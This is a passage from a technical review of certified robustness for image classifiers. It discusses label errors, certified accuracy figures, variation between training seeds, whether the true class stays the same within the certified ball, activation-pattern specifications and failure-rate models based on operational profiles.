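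They confirmed 15 errors among the 10,000 digits in the MNIST test set (0.15%) and 54 among the 10,000 photographs in the CIFAR-10 test set (0.54%). The rates were much higher in datasets with more classes to confuse, at 5.85% in CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and 5.83% in the ImageNet validation set, which researchers commonly use for testing. The average over the ten datasets was at least 3.3%. Any errors that the method failed to flag would raise these rates, but Northcutt's group also found that the workers' verdicts are sometimes wrong, even when all five agree.

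Suppose a picture of a cat is mislabelled "dog", and the certifier certifies the network's answer on it. If the network returns "dog", the picture counts towards certified accuracy, although the certified answer is wrong for the picture itself and, if label constancy holds, throughout the ball. If the network returns "cat", the picture counts as a failure, although the network is right on every picture the certificate covers.

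Wrong labels can thus raise or lower the measured figure by at most their share of the test set. The ImageNet network of Hu and colleagues has a certified accuracy of 41.2%. With a label error rate of 5.83%, the share of pictures whose classification is both certified and truly correct could be as low as about 35.4%. This is very unlikely, because the network would have to reproduce every wrong label, with a certificate each time.

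Networks do reproduce some labelling errors, though. Northcutt and colleagues found that on mislabelled pictures, larger networks agreed with the original labels more often than smaller ones, and with the corrected labels less often. They attribute this to large networks also learning the systematic mistakes of the people and programs that produced the labels. This matters for certification because the largest networks used there now have billions of weights, although the study compared ordinary networks. This effect did not change the ranking of networks on ImageNet or CIFAR-10 at the error rates they found.

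Some of the errors are also a problem for the theorem, which assumes that every input has exactly one true class. Of the 2,916 errors confirmed in ImageNet, the workers agreed on a single different label for 1,428. They agreed that both the recorded label and the suggested one applied to 597 pictures and that neither applied to 293, and they reached no majority on the remaining 598. The workers therefore did not provide a single value for F* on about half of these pictures.

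### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, report some of the highest recent figures for randomized smoothing. They add noise to a picture, remove it with an image-generating network, and pass the result to a classifier. Some noise remains, so they train the classifier on the cases where it is most misleading. The table compares their results with recent ones for Lipschitz networks (Hu) and for networks trained with interval bounds (Melis).

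| Test set | Norm and radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 36/255 (0.14) | 92.7% | 81.7% | Hu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 108/255 (0.42) | 92.7% | 55.8% | Hu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 1.0 | 75.2% | 46.6% | Hedayatnia and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 2/255 | 79.2% | 65.1% | Melis and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 53.7% | 35.8% | Melis and colleagues |
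| ImageNet | L2, 36/255 (0.14) | 57.0% | 41.2% | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | L2, 0.5 | 79% | 74% | Hedayatnia and colleagues |
| ImageNet | L2, 1.0 | 41.0% | 22.4% | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | L2, 1.0 | 79% | 64% | Hedayatnia and colleagues |

The rows are hard to compare. At a radius of 1.0 on ImageNet, smoothing's certified accuracy is 64%, almost three times the Lipschitz network's 22.4%. But Hedayatnia and colleagues certified only 100 randomly chosen ImageNet pictures, with 10,000 noisy copies of each. That gives a margin of 12.2 points, so the true figure could be as low as about 52%. This is still more than twice 22.4%, so the advantage is probably real. However, smoothing requires heavy computation for each picture, and its guarantee holds only with high probability. The CIFAR-10 figure of 46.6% comes from 500 pictures, so its margin is 5.5 points.

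Hu and colleagues trained a separate ImageNet network for each radius, so their two figures don't show what a single network can do at both. The network trained for the larger radius classifies only 41.0% of unaltered pictures correctly. They trained their CIFAR-10 network with extra pictures from an image generator. Without these, their best result at 36/255 was 73.2%.

Progress has been uneven. At an L2 radius of 1.0 on CIFAR-10, the original smoothing method of 2019 reached 22%, less than half the present figure. Lipschitz networks from 2021 reached about 62% at 36/255. At an L∞ radius of 8/255, however, networks trained with interval bounds have improved very little. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* reports 35.35% for a carefully tuned version of the basic interval method from 2018, about half a point below the 2026 figure in the table. The highest result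 at this radius among the methods that Melis and colleagues compare is 40.39%, from a specialised Lipschitz network published in 2022.

### Training the same network again

These figures are for particular trained networks. Training starts from random weights and visits the examples in random order, so running the same code on the same data with a different random seed produces a different network, which may have a different certified accuracy. The sampling margin does not include this variation, because it covers only how a fixed network's certified accuracy might differ on new pictures.

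Le and Cao measured the effect of the seed using a small four-layer network design. Their ten MNIST networks had nearly equal accuracy but very different numbers of certificates. The standard deviation between seeds in the share of pictures with a certificate, which is not the same as certified accuracy, was largest at an L∞ radius of 0.007, at 28.9 percentage points. It was 22.3 points at 0.006 and 20.5 at 0.008. For the networks that detect frost on Mars, also tested on 100 pictures, it was much smaller, between 4.9 and 6.3 points at five of the six radii they tried and 11.8 at the largest radius.

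Le and Cao compared this spread between seeds with the improvements claimed in 11 papers on certified robustness. The largest improvement in each paper ranged from 2.04 to 9.85 points, and none of the papers reported a confidence interval. The spread exceeded all of these improvements, so they conclude that such results are probably unconvincing.

That conclusion goes further than the experiment allows. The experiment used networks with ordinary training, which does nothing to make certification easier, whereas the 11 papers are about methods for improving certified robustness. It also used radii at which the share of certified pictures falls from high to low, so a slight difference between two networks can decide whether many pictures get a certificate. The MNIST radii are far below the 0.1 and 0.3 that researchers normally use for networks with certified training. For the Mars networks,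 the statistical test uses the largest of six standard deviations without correcting for that choice, and it narrowly supports a spread above 8.5 points (p = 0.046).

Le and Cao also tested whether a random seed that gives a network more certificates on some pictures does so on others. They split the 100 pictures in half and compared each network's number of certificates on the two halves. On MNIST the correlation was at least 0.97, so the differences between networks were real and held across pictures. On the Mars pictures it fell as low as 0.31, which Le and Cao take as a sign that certified robustness may not carry over to new data. But the test was probably too small to tell. With ten networks, a correlation of 0.31 is compatible with anything from about −0.4 to 0.8. A share measured on 50 pictures also has a standard error of around 7 points, more than the spread between the networks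 at most radii, although some of this error cancels because all the networks were tested on the same pictures.

The MNIST results mean that a developer who retrains a network has to run the certifier again, at least after ordinary training, even if accuracy has hardly changed. Choosing the best of several seeds by test score is a form of tuning on the test set, and for ten seeds and 100 pictures, the margin grows from 12.2 to 16.3 points.

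There is less evidence for certified training. De Palma (2026) compares the gains of recent methods in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* and notes that they come from single-seed results. Melis and colleagues report two results for their method on CIFAR-10 with the same main settings, one from a comparison with earlier work and the other from a controlled comparison. The certified accuracies were 65.08% and 65.20% at a radius of 2/255, and 35.84% and 35.60% at 8/255. Two pairs of results are too few to measure the spread, but they suggest it is a fraction of a point rather than 29 points. Even so, the 0.24-point difference at 8/255 is nearly as large as the method's 0.32-point lead over the best earlier network of its kind.

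## Is the true class the same throughout the ball?

Label constancy, the assumption that the true class is the same throughout the epsilon-ball, is a claim about pictures and how people label them. No analysis of the network can prove it, because a certifier works from the network, the input and ε, and none of these contains the true classes. Suppose a road authority tells its labellers that a stop sign more than half covered by snow now counts as "unreadable" instead of "stop". If snow covers just under half of the sign in a photograph, the ball around that photograph may now contain pictures of two classes instead of one. The network has not changed, so all its certificates still hold.

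When label constancy fails, a certificate can prove that the network makes a mistake. Suppose F classifies x correctly and has a certificate there, but the ball also contains a picture x′ of a different class. Then F(x′) = F(x) = F\*(x) ≠ F\*(x′), so F is wrong at x′. Such a picture is an invariance adversarial example, an input altered slightly so that its true class changes but the classifier's label does not.

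### Digits that people relabel

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, searched for such pictures among the MNIST digits. They chose MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which networks had become robust to large changes. Their program looked for pictures that people would relabel and did not consult any classifier under test. For the L∞ norm it worked in three steps:

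1. Take a test digit and collect training digits from another class that it could plausibly turn into. A 1, for example, was always paired with a 7 or a 4.
2. Rotate, shift, shear and resize these training digits by amounts that should not affect their class, and keep the version closest to the test digit.
3. Move each pixel of the test digit towards that version by at most ε.

With ε = 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, a white stroke can fade to 0.6 and the black background can brighten to 0.4. For L0, which counts changed pixels, the program grouped the differing pixels into clusters and tried to keep only the clusters needed to change the digit. Its successful examples changed an average of 26 of the 784 pixels. One member of the team also altered 50 test digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit.

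Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as successful only if at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new label.

| Alteration | Made by | Digits whose human label changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% |
| L0, about 26 pixels | Program | 55% |
| L∞, ε = 0.3 | Program | 21% |
| L∞, ε = 0.3 | Hand | 26% |
| L∞, ε = 0.4 | Program | 37% |
| L∞, ε = 0.4 | Hand | 88% |

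Careless labelling cannot explain these results, because all the labellers agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits and over 90% agreed on each of the other two. The percentages are also lower limits, because a failed attempt to change a digit's class does not show that the class is constant in the ball. At ε = 0.4, the program missed most of the class changes that a person with an image editor could find. At ε = 0.5, the class cannot be constant in every ball, because every pixel can move to 0.5, so the balls around digits of different classes all contain the same plain grey square.

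### A certified network that is wrong

Tramèr's group then tested a network that Huan Zhang and colleagues had published in 2019, with a certified accuracy of 87% at ε = 0.4. On the 100 digits that the program had altered within that radius, the network kept the original label for 96%, but its labels matched the human labellers' for only 63%. On the 50 digits altered by hand, its labels matched theirs for 12%, little better than the 10% expected from random guessing. A network unaffected by the alterations would have scored the same, since 63% and 12% are the shares of digits that did not count as relabelled.

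These figures also limit the network's accuracy against an adversary who may change the true class. If 87% of digits are correctly classified and certified, and 88% have a picture of another class in their ball, then at least 75% meet both conditions. The certificate guarantees that the network makes a mistake somewhere in the ball around each of these digits, so the adversary could reduce its accuracy to 25% or less. The 88% comes from only 50 digits, so the true share could be as low as about 76%, but even then the limit would be 37%. By Theorem 5.3 of Mangal and colleagues, accuracy under disturbance is at least the certified accuracy, but the theorem assumes label constancy, so this limit doesn't contradict it.

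*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the study, suggests how a network can be stable under such large changes. It describes a classifier that rounds every pixel to black or white before passing the image to a neural network. Most pixels in an MNIST digit are already close to 0 or 1, so a change of 0.4 rarely moves a pixel across the 0.5 threshold. The network therefore receives almost the same input, while people still see the grey strokes. In the paper's example, a one and a four become identical after rounding.

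Networks without any defence sometimes change their label when people do. On the relabelled digits at ε = 0.3, an ordinary network gave the new human label 33% of the time, while a network adversarially trained for that radius never did. These percentages come from a few dozen pictures at most, but every robust network in the comparison gave the new label less often than the ordinary one. If a network has a valid certificate for the original picture, its label cannot change within the certified radius, even where the human label does.

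### Would a better measure of distance help?

One remedy would be to define the ball with a distance that matches human judgement. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the true classes if every input is nearer to all inputs of its own class than to any input of a different class. They call the failure of this condition distance-oracle misalignment. The oracle is whatever assigns the true classes, in practice a group of people.

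The usual norms are a poor measure of whether an image's true class has changed. In one example, replacing the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple changes the picture by an L2 distance of 19. Random noise of the same size, spread over the whole photograph, is imperceptible. A network that keeps its label for every change of this size will classify the pineapple as a goldfinch. A smaller radius would give no guarantee against the noise.

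Their Lemma 4 states that building an aligned distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier. The proof shows how to turn each into the other:

- Given an aligned distance, store one labelled example of each class. To classify a new input, return the label of the nearest stored example. By the definition of alignment, the example from the input's own class is always the nearest, so the answer is always right. Ten stored pictures would be enough to classify every possible digit.
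- Given a perfect classifier, set the distance between two inputs to 0 if they get the same label and 1 if they don't. This distance is aligned.

Anyone who had the right distance would not need the network. Using a second network to judge similarity doesn't avoid the problem because an attacker might fool both networks at once, as Mangal and colleagues point out. They conclude that general similarity of meaning has no formal specification, and that certification should keep using norms, which have one.

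The lemma is a weaker objection to certification than it may seem. An aligned distance has to rank all pictures correctly, however far apart they are, whereas a certificate only requires a ball that stays inside one class. A small enough ball around a clear picture surely meets that requirement, but the lemma doesn't establish how small it must be.

### The gap between classes

Defenders of certification can cite *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, in which Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the smallest L∞ distance between any two training images with different labels in each of four datasets. These included SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, and Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into broader ones.

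| Dataset | Usual ε | Smallest gap | Gap ÷ ε | Half the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 7.4 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 6.8 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 3.0 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 36 | 0.090 |

The gap is about three to seven times the usual ε in the first three datasets and much more in the fourth. Yang's group had to exclude a handful of pictures to get these figures, including some that appeared twice with different labels. They also proved that if inputs of different classes are always at least 2r apart, some classifier is both perfectly accurate and robust at radius r. This classifier gives each input the class of the nearest possible example. They conclude that accuracy and robustness need not conflict.

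The theorem defines a correct output as one that matches the label at the centre of the ball. It doesn't establish that this label fits every other input in the ball, and the altered digits show that it may not. Differently labelled training digits are at least 0.737 apart, so balls of radius ε = 0.3 around them cannot overlap. Yet people gave a different label to 21% of the digits that the program altered within that radius and to 26% of those altered by hand.

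Those altered pictures lie in the empty space between the dataset's digits. Tramèr's group suspect that even an infinite dataset of this kind might contain none of them, because the makers of MNIST centred and straightened its digits and made them nearly black and white. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only samples, which does not settle how far apart the classes are in the underlying distribution.

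The distance between two differently labelled pictures limits the radius within which the true class can stay constant around both, because the picture halfway between them cannot belong to both classes. For the closest such pair in the MNIST training set, the balls meet at a radius of 0.37. At ε = 0.4, the true class therefore cannot be constant in the ball around every training digit, however people would label the pictures in between.

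### Do photographs change class inside the usual balls?

A more persuasive point in the reply is that researchers certify photographs at much smaller radii than 0.4. On CIFAR-10, the common L∞ radii are 2/255 and 8/255, or about 0.008 and 0.031. Human labellers would have to judge whether the class can change within those distances.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested the larger radius, 8/255, in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Their best network classified 73.71% of CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 attacked pictures that the network got wrong. A picture still counted as fitting its original label if two of the four chose that label or one person chose it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 pictures (7.3% of the test set) no longer fitted their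 original labels. In about 280 of these (39%), most of the people chose the same label as the network. The rest no longer showed anything clearly.

The few labellers were members of the research team, and some of the pictures may have been hard to recognise before the attack. Even so, accuracy averaged 25% lower on the attacked pictures than on the originals. More balls may contain a class change than the study found, because the attack was designed to fool the network, not people, and nobody relabelled the 7,371 pictures on which it failed.

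A network with a certified accuracy of 100% at this radius would have to misclassify the about 280 altered pictures that clearly show another class. Current certified accuracies at 8/255 are around 36% to 40%, still far from this limit.

*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) gives two more cases at 8/255, both from CIFAR-100. A lecture audience took an altered image of a house for a road and an altered image of the sea for a mountain. This evidence is anecdotal, since the audience saw only two images and chose from a short list of classes.

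The best evidence for larger photographs and the L2 norm comes from Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo's *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023). They showed people altered ImageNet photographs for a fifth of a second each and asked them to choose among nine categories. When an adversarially trained network designed the changes, an L2 distance of 30 was enough for about 90% of answers to differ from the original category. When the changes were designed to steer people towards a particular category, people picked it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Longer viewing times, up to 0.8 seconds, made little difference.

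An L2 distance of 30 is well below the typical distance between natural photographs, so for photographs too, being far apart does not guarantee that the label stays the same within smaller distances. But 30 is also about ten times the largest radius commonly certified on ImageNet, which is around 3. It is equivalent to changing every colour value by about 20 grey levels. At the same distance, changes designed with an ordinary network had almost no effect on people. Earlier researchers had used such networks and concluded that human judgement was stable, so a failure to find changes that affect people may reflect a weak search method.

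None of these studies tested an L∞ radius of 2/255 or an L2 radius of 1 or less. At those radii, it is very plausible that the true class of a clear photograph of a large object stays the same throughout the ball, but this remains an assumption.

The assumption that the true class is the same throughout the ball is less plausible for small or faint objects. Tramèr and colleagues note that a small L2 change is enough to hide a small object. Suppose a distant red light covers four pixels and raises their red values by half the full scale. Removing it changes the picture by an L2 distance of 0.5 × √4 = 1.0, so the ball of radius 1 contains a picture with no red light. Under L∞, the object's contrast matters but its size doesn't. At a radius of 8/255, an object can vanish if it differs from its background by up to 16 grey levels, because the object and the background can each move 8 levels towards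 the other. A pedestrian in dark clothing at night might be that faint. A radius that preserves the true class in close-up photographs can therefore be too large for distant or poorly lit objects on a road.

A developer also can't rely on a robust network to show where the true class changes. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 pictures on which pairs of robust ImageNet networks disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each of the four networks matched people's choices about half the time, but the average had to be 50% because exactly one network in each pair could match any given answer. Seventeen other robust networks, which were not used to make the pictures, provide a better test. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3%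 of the time. The pictures were not slight alterations of photographs, so they don't test label constancy directly, but the results do show that class boundaries differ between robust networks and people.

### Pictures with more than one right label

Label constancy also assumes that the picture at the centre has a single true class. Many pictures do not, such as the 597 in ImageNet for which the labellers in Northcutt's study accepted two labels. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) treats this ambiguity as overlap between classes. Even the best possible classifier is sometimes wrong where classes overlap, and the paper derives an upper bound on certified accuracy from the amount of overlap.

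Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Relaxing Local Robustness*, change the property to be certified instead. Let Fᵏ(x) be the set of the k labels with the highest scores at x. Their relaxed top-K robustness holds at x if, for some k no larger than K,

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, Fᵏ(x′) = Fᵏ(x).

The labels may change order within the set, but none may enter or leave it. A stricter version, affinity robustness, also requires all the labels in the set to belong to a group that the developer approved in advance, such as "highway" and "river".

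EuroSAT is a collection of satellite pictures in ten land-use classes. Each picture has one recorded label, although a highway often runs through farmland or crosses a river. A standard network trained for certification could not certify 39% of the highway pictures. A network trained for the relaxed property with K = 3 could certify 72% of those, often with a set of classes such as "highway" and "annual crop".

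| Property certified on EuroSAT, radius 0.141 | Certified accuracy | Pictures without a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard local robustness | 74.9% | 20.4% |
| Approved groups of highway, river and crops | 81.9% | 15.1% |
| Any set of up to three labels | 90.8% | 7.3% |

Part of the improvement comes from easier scoring, since a set counts as correct if it contains the recorded label. But the relaxed property also requires only a weaker assumption, that the true class stays in the set throughout the ball, even if it changes. For example, if the certified set is "highway" and "annual crop", and a small change hides the road, the remaining field still belongs to a class in the set.

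Someone still has to establish that premise by looking at pictures, and the user gets a less specific answer. The loss of specificity may be acceptable for a land-use map, but a certified set that contains both "pedestrian" and "clear road" cannot be used to decide whether a car should brake.

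## How far beyond the tested images do certificates reach?

A certificate covers the images inside one ball, and a new photograph almost never falls inside the ball around an old one. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le et al., 2022) reports that certified balls around the MNIST training digits contain 0% of the test digits, although people wrote both sets in much the same way.

One of their examples uses a test picture of a 1 and the training picture closest to it. An adversarial example that the network labels as an 8 lies at an L∞ distance of only 0.2 from that training picture. Any certified ball around the training picture must therefore have a radius below 0.2, so it cannot reach the test picture, which is much further away. Pictures of the same digit are generally far apart. Even the two most similar pictures in each class differ by clearly more than 0.05, the largest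 radius in the 2021 verification competition.

Such gaps are almost inevitable with the L∞ norm. Most pixels in an MNIST digit are nearly black or nearly white, so if two people draw the same stroke one pixel apart, some pixel changes by almost the full scale. The distance between the two images is then close to 1, even though a reader sees the same digit.

### Filling the space with balls

Certifying more pictures would close some of the gaps. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, and an L∞ ball of radius 8/255 is a box with sides of 16/255. Dividing the volume of the whole space by the volume of one box gives

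(255 ÷ 16)³⁰⁷² ≈ 10³⁶⁹⁴ balls.

Whole boxes do not fit exactly, so a covering needs 16 along each axis, or about 10³⁶⁹⁹ boxes in total. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 images in all.

This number overstates the difficulty, because nearly all of those boxes contain only coloured static. Natural images occupy a tiny part of the space, and a developer needs to cover only that part. Nobody knows how many balls that would take, but it could still be far too many. Suppose the pictures from a car's camera varied in only 20 independent ways, such as the height of the sun and the distance to the next car, and each needed 16 steps. Covering every combination would take 16²⁰ balls, or about 10²⁴.

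### No classifier is robust everywhere

Even unlimited computing power would not produce a certificate at every point. Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, prove that a classifier that returns at least two different labels cannot be robust everywhere, whatever the value of ε. On a straight line between two inputs with different labels, the label must change somewhere, and every ball around that point, however small, contains inputs with different labels. In the two-input network used earlier, the label changes from "stop" to "yield" on the line from (0.6, 0.2) to (0.3, 0.5), with a tie at (0.4, 0.4).

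A competition problem concerns only the ball around one given picture, so a class change elsewhere does not make the proof for that ball false. The theorem therefore does not support Izza and Marques-Silva's conclusions that efforts to certify robustness are "necessarily futile" and that competition results declaring a network robust must be wrong. It also leaves open whether a network can be robust at every picture that will occur in service. The midpoint between a photograph of a cat and a photograph of a truck is a double exposure that no camera is likely to take, so a class boundary there may do no harm. Izza and Marques-Silva answer that developers have to infer the likely inputs from a negligible fraction of the input space, and that an unlikely input is still possible. This is a fair warning against assuming that a test set contains every input a system will receive, but it does not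 refute individual certificates.

Some researchers avoid the problem by adding a label, "abstain", which the classifier returns wherever it cannot certify its answer at radius ε. Two inputs within ε of each other then never receive different ordinary labels, anywhere in the space, because a certificate at one means the network's underlying answer is the same at the other, which therefore gets either the same label or "abstain". With an L2 radius of 0.2, the two-input network would return "stop" at (0.6, 0.2), where its Lipschitz certificate has a radius of 0.236. It would return "abstain" at the tie and at (0.3, 0.5), where the radius is 0.141.

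This guarantee holds everywhere, but it covers only consistency. A classifier that always answers "dog" meets it without ever abstaining. The guarantee also doesn't establish how often a useful classifier would abstain on new pictures, and each new picture needs its own certificate, which the next section discusses.

### Activation patterns instead of balls

Geng's group replace the ball with a region defined by what happens inside the network. Recall that each ReLU is either on or off for a given input. For the digit 1, their method has three steps:

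1. Run all the training pictures of a 1 through the network and record which ReLUs are on.
2. List as "on" every ReLU that was on for at least 99% of these pictures, and as "off" every ReLU that was on for at most 1%. Ignore the rest.
3. Ask a verifier to prove that the network returns "1" for every possible input that puts all the listed ReLUs in their listed states.

A neural activation pattern is a list of neuron states. The inputs that match it form a region with no centre or radius, so the region can include pictures that are far apart. For an MNIST network with layers of 256 ReLUs, the verifier Marabou proved that every possible input matching the pattern for the digit 1 is classified as a 1. The pattern matches 959 (84%) of the 1,135 test pictures of that digit.

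The developer chooses the 99% threshold. Lowering it puts more ReLUs on the list, so fewer pictures match. The table shows the effect on the pattern for 0 and on the totals for all ten digits.

| Setting | Zeros that match the pattern for 0 (of 980) | Other digits that match it | Test pictures that match their own digit's pattern (of 10,000) | Matches with another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
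| 1.00 | 967 | 20 | 9,749 | 208 |
| 0.99 | 775 | 1 | 7,815 | 24 |
| 0.95 | 376 | 0 | 2,924 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 111 | 0 | 778 | 0 |

At a setting of 0.99, Geng and colleagues also proved that no input can match two patterns. So 7,839 test pictures match exactly one pattern, and 24 of them (0.3%) match a pattern for a digit other than their label. Some mismatches may come from the data, since they found test pictures that people could also read as a digit other than the label.

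The proof establishes that the network returns "1" for every input that matches the pattern for 1, but not that every such input is a picture of a 1. If someone swapped the labels "1" and "7", the pattern would stay the same and the verifier would prove that every matching input gets the label "7". The evidence that the pattern picks out ones comes from the labelled test set, where none of the 8,865 other digits match it. By the earlier sampling arithmetic, 959 matches without a mistake show with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.3% of matching pictures are other digits, provided new pictures come from the same source.

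A single image that is not a 0 matches the pattern for 0. If a verifier proved that the network returns "0" for every matching image, it would also prove that the network misclassifies this one.

Geng and colleagues suggest that the pattern for 1 could serve as a machine-checkable definition of the digit, but it leaves out 16% of the ones and refers to the ReLUs of one network. Their results on CIFAR-10 are more limited. They combined patterns with balls of radius 0.12, about four times the usual 8/255. At a setting of 0.90, the proof succeeded for three of seven pictures, and each successful proof ruled out only one of the nine wrong labels.

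A later paper, *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024), enlarges the regions by removing from the patterns any ReLUs that the proof does not need. One example is a small network that advises aircraft on how to avoid collisions. For one kind of head-on encounter, balls around three reference points cover 4.23% of the region that belongs to the advice "weak left". A pattern learned from the same three points covers 10.61%, and a trimmed pattern learned from the whole region covers 32.43%. The paper also estimates such patterns for VGG-19, an image network from 2014, but does not verify them, because the verifiers do not scale to a network that large.

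### From local results to a failure rate

A user may need only an estimate of how often the classifier will be wrong, not certificates covering every possible picture. Zhao and colleagues built a model that combines local results into such an estimate. The model relies on the operational profile, which is the probability distribution of the inputs the system will receive in use.

The model divides the input space into m cells, each small enough to have a single true class. For cell i, Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in the cell, and λᵢ is the probability that the network misclassifies a random input from it. The probability of misclassifying the next input is then

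λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ.

Suppose a network's failure rates in three cells are 0.1%, 1% and 40%. For a user whose inputs fall in those cells 70%, 25% and 5% of the time, the overall failure rate λ is 0.07% + 0.25% + 2% ≈ 2.3%. For another user of the same network, with the same certificates, the shares are 55%, 25% and 20%, and λ is 8.3%.

Software engineers have long weighted faults by how often users run into them. In a classic study of IBM products, about a third of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, calculates that removing 100 such faults would prevent one failure every 50 years, while removing a single fault that appears every five years would prevent ten times as many failures. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples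 for Reliable Deep Learning*, apply the same reasoning to adversarial examples. They propose that testers look for the examples users are likely to meet, because repairing the others hardly improves reliability.

An assessor can use certificates to set λᵢ in the model. If a certificate covers a whole cell and the network's label is the true class, λᵢ is zero. If it covers only part of the cell, a cautious assessor can count the rest as failures, but in high dimensions this makes the certificate almost useless. A certified box with 99% of the width of a CIFAR-10 cell contains only 0.99³⁰⁷² of its volume, or about 4 parts in 10¹⁴, so the assessor would have to set λᵢ to almost 1. In their experiments, Zhao and colleagues instead estimate λᵢ by sampling altered inputs. This estimates what fraction of inputs fail, but lacks a certificate's guarantee for every input it covers.

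The model makes six assumptions:

1. The unknown values of λᵢ and Opᵢ are all independent of one another.
2. Every real classification problem has a distance r within which the true class is stable, and the existing data are enough to estimate it.
3. The existing data are a random sample from the operational profile.
4. All the inputs in a cell with a radius below r share one true class.
5. In every cell, the network is more accurate than random guessing.
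6. All the inputs within a cell are equally likely.

The assumptions about r amount to assuming label constancy. Zhao and colleagues base them on the gaps between classes that Yang's group measured, but those gaps do not guarantee label constancy. They also concede that the data may not represent the operational profile, since developers often collect similar numbers of pictures for each class, even when some classes are rare in service. They justify the independence assumption mainly as a mathematical convenience.

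### How empty cells get their labels

To find λᵢ, an assessor has to know the cell's true class. If the cell contains labelled data, Zhao and colleagues use the labels, and set λᵢ to 1 if they disagree. Many cells contain no data, and for these they draw random inputs from the cell, run the network on them and take the most common prediction as the true class.

In an empty cell, λᵢ therefore measures how often the network departs from its own most common label. If the network gives the same wrong label throughout the cell, λᵢ is zero and the cell counts as perfectly reliable. Swapping the network's labels would not change λᵢ in any empty cell. So for these cells the model measures local robustness, although Zhao and colleagues insist that only robustness to the true label is evidence of reliability.

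They rely on the network being better than random guessing in every cell, and they admit that this is a strong assumption if some regions have very poor accuracy. With ten classes, even this assumption doesn't guarantee that the vote picks the right class. A network that gives the right label to 30% of a cell and a particular wrong label to 40% is three times as accurate as random guessing, but the vote picks the wrong class.

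The published results are consistent with this problem. The table compares the model's estimates with the error rate on labelled test data. The inputs in the three artificial datasets are points in a square, so the model could evaluate every cell.

| Data | Test error | Estimated failure rate λ |
|---|---|---|
| Points in a square, main example | 1.8% | 0.49% |
| Points in a square, sparse data | 8.0% | 0.83% |
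| Points in a square, dense data | 0.79% | 0.52% |
| MNIST | 2.4% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.5% | 23.4% |

If the test points come from the operational profile, their error rate is already a fair estimate of λ, and it uses real labels. Yet the model's estimate is lower for all three artificial datasets, and almost ten times lower for the sparse one. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the robustness of the networks, but the voting rule can also hide errors. Because the rule labels more cells when data are sparse, hidden errors would explain why the gap is largest for the sparse dataset and smallest for the dense one. An assessor who trusted the model on the sparse dataset would expect one mistake in 120 inputs (0.83%), but the actual rate might be one in 12. The upper confidence limit that Zhao and colleagues report, also 0.83% after rounding, does not account for cells with the wrong label.

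### Why the estimates for images exceed the test error

For images, the estimates are higher than the test error, at 3.7% against 2.4% on MNIST and 23.4% against 8.5% on CIFAR-10. Zhao and colleagues could not examine every cell of pixel space, so they used an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress a picture and rebuild it, to reduce each MNIST picture to 8 numbers and each CIFAR-10 picture to 16. They divided this smaller space into cells and took samples from each of the 170,000 most probable cells for MNIST and the 23,000 most probable for CIFAR-10. They then tested the classifier on randomly altered pictures around those samples.

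The test error counts mistakes on the original pictures only, whereas the estimate also counts mistakes on the altered ones. These networks were trained in the ordinary way and were not robust, so the alterations caused many extra mistakes. The estimate also depends on the operational profile. On MNIST, weighting every cell equally would raise the average to 10.7%, because the failures are concentrated in cells that inputs seldom reach. On CIFAR-10 the profile is flatter, and the equal-weight average is 23.8%, almost the same as the estimate.

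If the test pictures represent service conditions, they already contain whatever noise the camera adds, and 8.5% is the better estimate of the failure rate in service for CIFAR-10. Zhao and colleagues regard the altered pictures as extra test cases that make the assessment more trustworthy. That is reasonable if the test pictures are cleaner than those the system will receive and the alterations resemble real ones. However, giving every input in a small box the same probability mostly produces fine static, not the effects of rain or a dirty lens. Zhao and colleagues list the realistic distribution of inputs within a small region among the open problems.

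### Later versions of the model

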